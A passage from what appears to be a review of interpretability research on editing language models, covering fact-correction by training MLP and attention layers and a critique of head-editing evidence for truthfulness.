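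Their main experiment replaced true answers with false ones, so it is only indirect evidence about correcting errors. If a fact is missing, there is no stored copy to locate, so an editor has to choose a layer where adding the fact will work. If the model has the fact but doesn't select it, writing it in again may be less useful than strengthening it at the last token. Yu, Cao and colleagues proposed a method for both cases, which trains MLP blocks to retrieve the answer and attention to favour it over the false one. On reworded versions of questions the models had got wrong, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 4 to 11 percentage points. But they did not compare it with the same training aimed at other layers, so the gain does not confirm that they chose the right layers.

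A similar problem affects edits to heads. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) re-examined a method that makes a model more truthful by shifting the outputs of 16 selected heads out of 1,024. Shifting the selected heads worked much better than shifting random ones, which often had no noticeable effect. This result may not mean that the selected heads are special, because the method also estimates a direction in which to shift each head. That estimate could be very noisy for heads whose outputs predict truthfulness poorly, so the random heads may have failed only because their estimated directions were poor.
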